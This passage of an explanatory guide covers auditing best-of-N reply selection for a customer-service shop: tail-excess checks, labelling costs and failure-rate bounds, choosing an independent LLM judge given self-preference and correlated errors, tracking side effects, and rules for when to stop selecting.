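where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Draft j wins when it is among the N drafts and the other N − 1 all rank below it. Suppose five drafts, from the lowest score to the highest, are bad, bad, good, good and bad. The chance of a good reply is 40% at N = 1, 50% at N = 2, 40% at N = 3, 20% at N = 4 and zero at N = 5. If staff label only some of the drafts, the shop divides each label's contribution by the chance that the draft had of entering the sample.

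The fifth step is necessary because the result for the N that looks best on noisy data is usually slightly inflated by chance. The data should be split by message, since drafts for the same message tend to share faults.

### How the audit performed

Gui and colleagues tested a version of this on their 65 pairs of task set and reward model, with 32 answers per prompt. Every answer already had a correctness label, so they did not need to sample. They calculated the tail excess, which is the average quality of the four top-ranked answers minus that of all 32. If the tail excess was negative on one half of the data, they capped N at whichever of eight values did best on that half. Otherwise they left N at 32.

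With two halves per pair, there were 130 tests. In nine of them, the cap that did best on one half gave a statistically supported gain on the other, and eight of the nine were on the programming tasks. Tail excess predicted these cases with an AUC of 0.983, meaning that a randomly chosen case where the cap helped has lower tail excess than a randomly chosen case where it didn't 98.3% of the time. Ordinary ranking accuracy had an AUC of 0.972, and the 95% interval for the difference between the two AUCs includes zero.

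The caps raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 percentage points compared with always using N = 32. Nearly all of the average gain came from the six pairs with negative tail excess, where accuracy rose by 9.2 points. Soft Best-of-N, tuned on the same halves, gained 0.68 points overall and also 9.2 points in those six pairs.

These results support using a labelled pool to find a harmful reward model and to choose a safer N. They don't show that a cap is better than a softer rule, or that tail excess is a better warning than ranking accuracy, which the shop can measure without sampling the top-scoring programs so heavily. They also apply only to the generators in the collection. Each of the six failing reward models improved some generators' programs and worsened others', so the shop should repeat the audit whenever it changes its generator.

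Predicting which caps were useful required labels. When Gui and colleagues used only the spread of the top scores, the AUC was 0.355, worse than guessing.

The tail excess also depends on the width of the top group. In the 30/69/1 example, 92% of the top eighth of drafts are good, so the tail excess for that group is 0.62. For the top 1% it is −0.30. A team that plans to use best-of-100 therefore needs to examine the top 1%, because 63% of its winners will come from there.

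A positive tail excess doesn't rule out over-optimisation. If half of the top 1% were good replies instead of false promises, the tail excess there would be 0.20, but the chance of a good reply would still fall from 93% at N = 10 to 68% at N = 100. The full best-of-N curve would show this decline.

### What the labels cost

A random sample of 1,000 drafts contains only about ten from the top 1%. If all ten are good, the failure rate in that group could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. To find 300 drafts from the top 1% by random sampling, staff would have to read about 30,000, which would take 1,000 hours at two minutes each. Reading only the 300 top-ranked drafts would take ten hours, although the generator would still have to write all 30,000.

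Suppose staff label 300 survivors and find no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^300. That chance is 5% when p is 0.99%, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. One failure among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 labels without a failure.

The calculation treats the labels as independent, so each survivor should come from a different message. It also assumes that staff recognise every failure. If they miss half of the false promises, the bound doubles to 2%.

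### Why a pool can't vouch for a larger N

The bound applies only at the selection strength the shop tested. In the earlier example where one draft in 10,000 makes a false promise, best-of-100 fails only about 1% of the time, but far larger batches do worse than random choice.

The formula for V(N) has the same limit, because it is impossible to choose N drafts from a pool of K when N is larger than K. Adding messages does not raise this limit. A thousand messages with 100 drafts each give 100,000 drafts, but the formula still only works up to N = 100 because drafts are ranked separately for each message. The estimate is also noisy when N is close to K, because at N = K it uses only one draft per message. With 100 messages, its standard error can reach five percentage points.

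Gui and colleagues therefore advise against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the pool. They suggest looking at how quickly bad drafts become rarer as the score increases. The shop could plot the share of bad drafts above each score on a logarithmic scale. If the line bends steadily downwards, the errors look light-tailed. If it flattens, that suggests the errors are heavy-tailed and the curve will eventually decline. But a rare kind of error may not appear in the plot.

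### Choosing an independent judge

Few teams can have people label the outputs for every check, so they often use a language model as the judge. The judge should not share training data or a model family with the classifier used for selection. If it does, it may approve the same bad drafts that the classifier overrates. This kind of error occurred in chemistry with control classifiers that shared training data with the selecting classifier. The judge should also be unrelated to the generator, because language models tend to favour text from related models.

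In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. Every model favoured itself, by between 0.32 and 2.94 places. The models did not know who had written each answer, and telling them reduced the bias by only 0.09 places. Removing the scoring criteria also made little difference. Ansari and colleagues had not finished comparing the rankings with doctors' opinions, so the study shows how much the models disagree but not which of them is right.

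A judge model can be biased towards answers from a related model even if it never judges its own output. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared four families of open-weight models, holding the family that wrote the answers fixed and varying the judge. Judges supported answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than judges from other families did. The bias remained when the researchers controlled for human judgements of quality. Familiarity may explain part of it, since text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to the judge, per token.

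*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) cautions that some apparent self-preference may be ordinary error, since a judge facing a hard question might choose another model's wrong answer as readily as its own. Whatever explains the apparent preference, a judge that can't recognise a wrong answer is a poor check.

Shared training data can produce a similar bias. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained small "student" models on text from larger ones, then had related and unrelated models judge the students. They measured bias as the percentage by which a student's win rate under the related judge exceeds its average under both judges. If a student wins 60% of comparisons under the related judge and 40% under the other, its average is 50% and the bias is 20%.

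| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training text | Average bias |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's text | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same series of models | 8.9% |
| Different series from the same company | 2.8% |

These figures come from pairing GPT-4o with Gemini 1.5, and pairing GPT-4o with Llama 3.3 showed almost no bias. Still, training on another model's text can bias a judge toward that model more than coming from the same company does. If the shop's classifier learned from a language model's ratings, the shop should avoid using that model, or any model trained on its outputs, as the checking judge. It is hard to verify which models were trained on those outputs because developers often don't disclose their training data.

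Choosing a judge from a different company is not enough. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often judges make mistakes on the same items. Leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models. The correlation was only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones. In the earlier example with two translation metrics, a correlation of 0.42 would make the second metric overstate the real gain by 42%, and a correlation of 0.07 by 7%. The comparison is rough because that example used continuous scores instead of right-or-wrong verdicts.

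The small models were the more independent judges, but they were right on only 66% of the pairs, compared with 92% for GPT, Claude and Grok. A weak judge can still detect a trend over enough replies if its errors are unrelated to the classifier's. If a strong judge shares the classifier's errors, its results will be misleading however many replies it scores.

A panel of judges adds less than its size suggests. With n judges and an average error correlation of ρ, it contains about as much information as

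n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families, which makes them equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Agreement among automatic judges therefore cannot replace human labels.

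Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure shared errors. For the shop, the most useful examples are bad drafts that the classifier selected. If the checking judge approves 10% of bad drafts in general but 60% of the bad drafts the classifier selected, it shares errors with the classifier. The shop should also show the judge each pair of replies in both orders, because reversing the order changed the judges' verdict in 55% of pairs in Awuni and colleagues' experiment.

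### Side effects to track

Average quality can hold steady while something else gets worse, so the shop should record several other measures in every round.

| Side effect | What to record | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Less variety | Average similarity between drafts for the same message | Drafts become more alike from round to round |
| Greater length | Typical length of all drafts and of survivors | The gain in quality disappears among replies of similar length |
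| Narrower coverage | Acceptance rate and quality for each topic and customer group | One topic or group falls behind the others |
| Rejection of good drafts | Quality of a random sample of rejected drafts | The filter discards a growing share of the good drafts |

Length needs particular care because the checking judge may reward it too. Ansari and colleagues found that an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, even after they allowed for which model wrote it. In conversations between doctors and patients, the difference was as large as three places. A longer answer may also be more complete, so comparing replies of similar length helps to show whether the judge is rewarding completeness or length itself.

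To check coverage, the shop would need to sample small groups of customers separately. If 2% of messages come from customers who write in a particular dialect, a random sample of 300 survivors contains about six replies to them. Even if all six are good, the failure rate for that group could be as high as 39%. The shop should also count messages for which no draft passes, since the survivors include no replies to them.

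Labelling rejected drafts shows how many good ones a filter discards. In the 30/69/1 example, 90% of the drafts kept by a top-10% filter are good. But 23% of the rejected drafts are also good, and these make up 70% of all the good drafts. This does little harm if the shop needs only one reply per message. It matters much more if the kept drafts become training data, especially if the rejected good drafts are mostly about the same few subjects.

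### When to stop

Within a single round, the shop can raise N until the best-of-N curve stops rising, if the curve has only one peak. When labels are noisy, a more cautious choice is the smallest N whose estimated quality is within one standard error of the highest value on the curve. This usually sacrifices little quality, because peaks tend to be broad, and it keeps N further from the point where quality starts to fall. N should never exceed the size of the pool.

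When survivors shape the next round, the shop also needs a rule for ending the loop. Before the first round, it should set a limit for each side effect and put aside messages that play no part in training or selection. After each round, it continues only if:

- the independent judge prefers the new replies to those from the last accepted round by more than the margin of error; and
- no side effect has passed its limit.

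Otherwise it stops and goes back to the last accepted generator.

The rule requires evidence of improvement because a decline is hard to detect. A shop that waited for clear evidence of harm could go through several rounds of small losses first. If the judge compares old and new replies to 300 messages, the 95% margin of error is 5.7 percentage points, so the new replies have to win about 56% of the comparisons to show an improvement. Confirming a win rate of 52% would take about 2,400 comparisons.

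The shop should use new messages for each check. If it keeps using the same ones to decide which changes to accept, it starts to favour changes that suit those particular messages. Repeated checks also give bad changes more chances to pass. In ten independent tests of changes that make no difference, the chance that at least one appears to be an improvement is 22%.

In the earlier example of repeated filtering, where only false promises survive the second round, this rule would accept the first round and reject the second. Auditing the first generator's drafts would have revealed the problem one round earlier, because the second round's survivors correspond to the top 1% of those drafts.

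### When nobody can label true quality

When human labels are unavailable, Khalaf and colleagues suggest using labels from a stronger but more expensive model. The shop can then run the same audit, but how far it can trust the result depends on how independent that judge is. If two unrelated judges disagree about whether quality is still rising, the shop should stop at the strongest setting where both judges still show improvement.

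Sometimes a true measure of quality is available only after a delay. The shop may not know whether a reply was helpful until the customer writes again or asks for a refund. It could send the more strongly selected replies to a small random share of customers and wait for the results before sending such replies to everyone. A check that covers only part of quality, such as whether the refund amount matches the order, can justify stopping but not stronger selection, because the replies may have faults that the check doesn't cover.

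Without such evidence, the shop can limit N according to the risk it will accept, since best-of-N makes any fault at most N times as common. If the shop estimates from past complaints that one unfiltered draft in 10,000 contains a false promise, and it can tolerate one in 1,000 replies, then N should be at most 10. If some customers never report the false promises they receive, the estimate will be too low and this limit too high.
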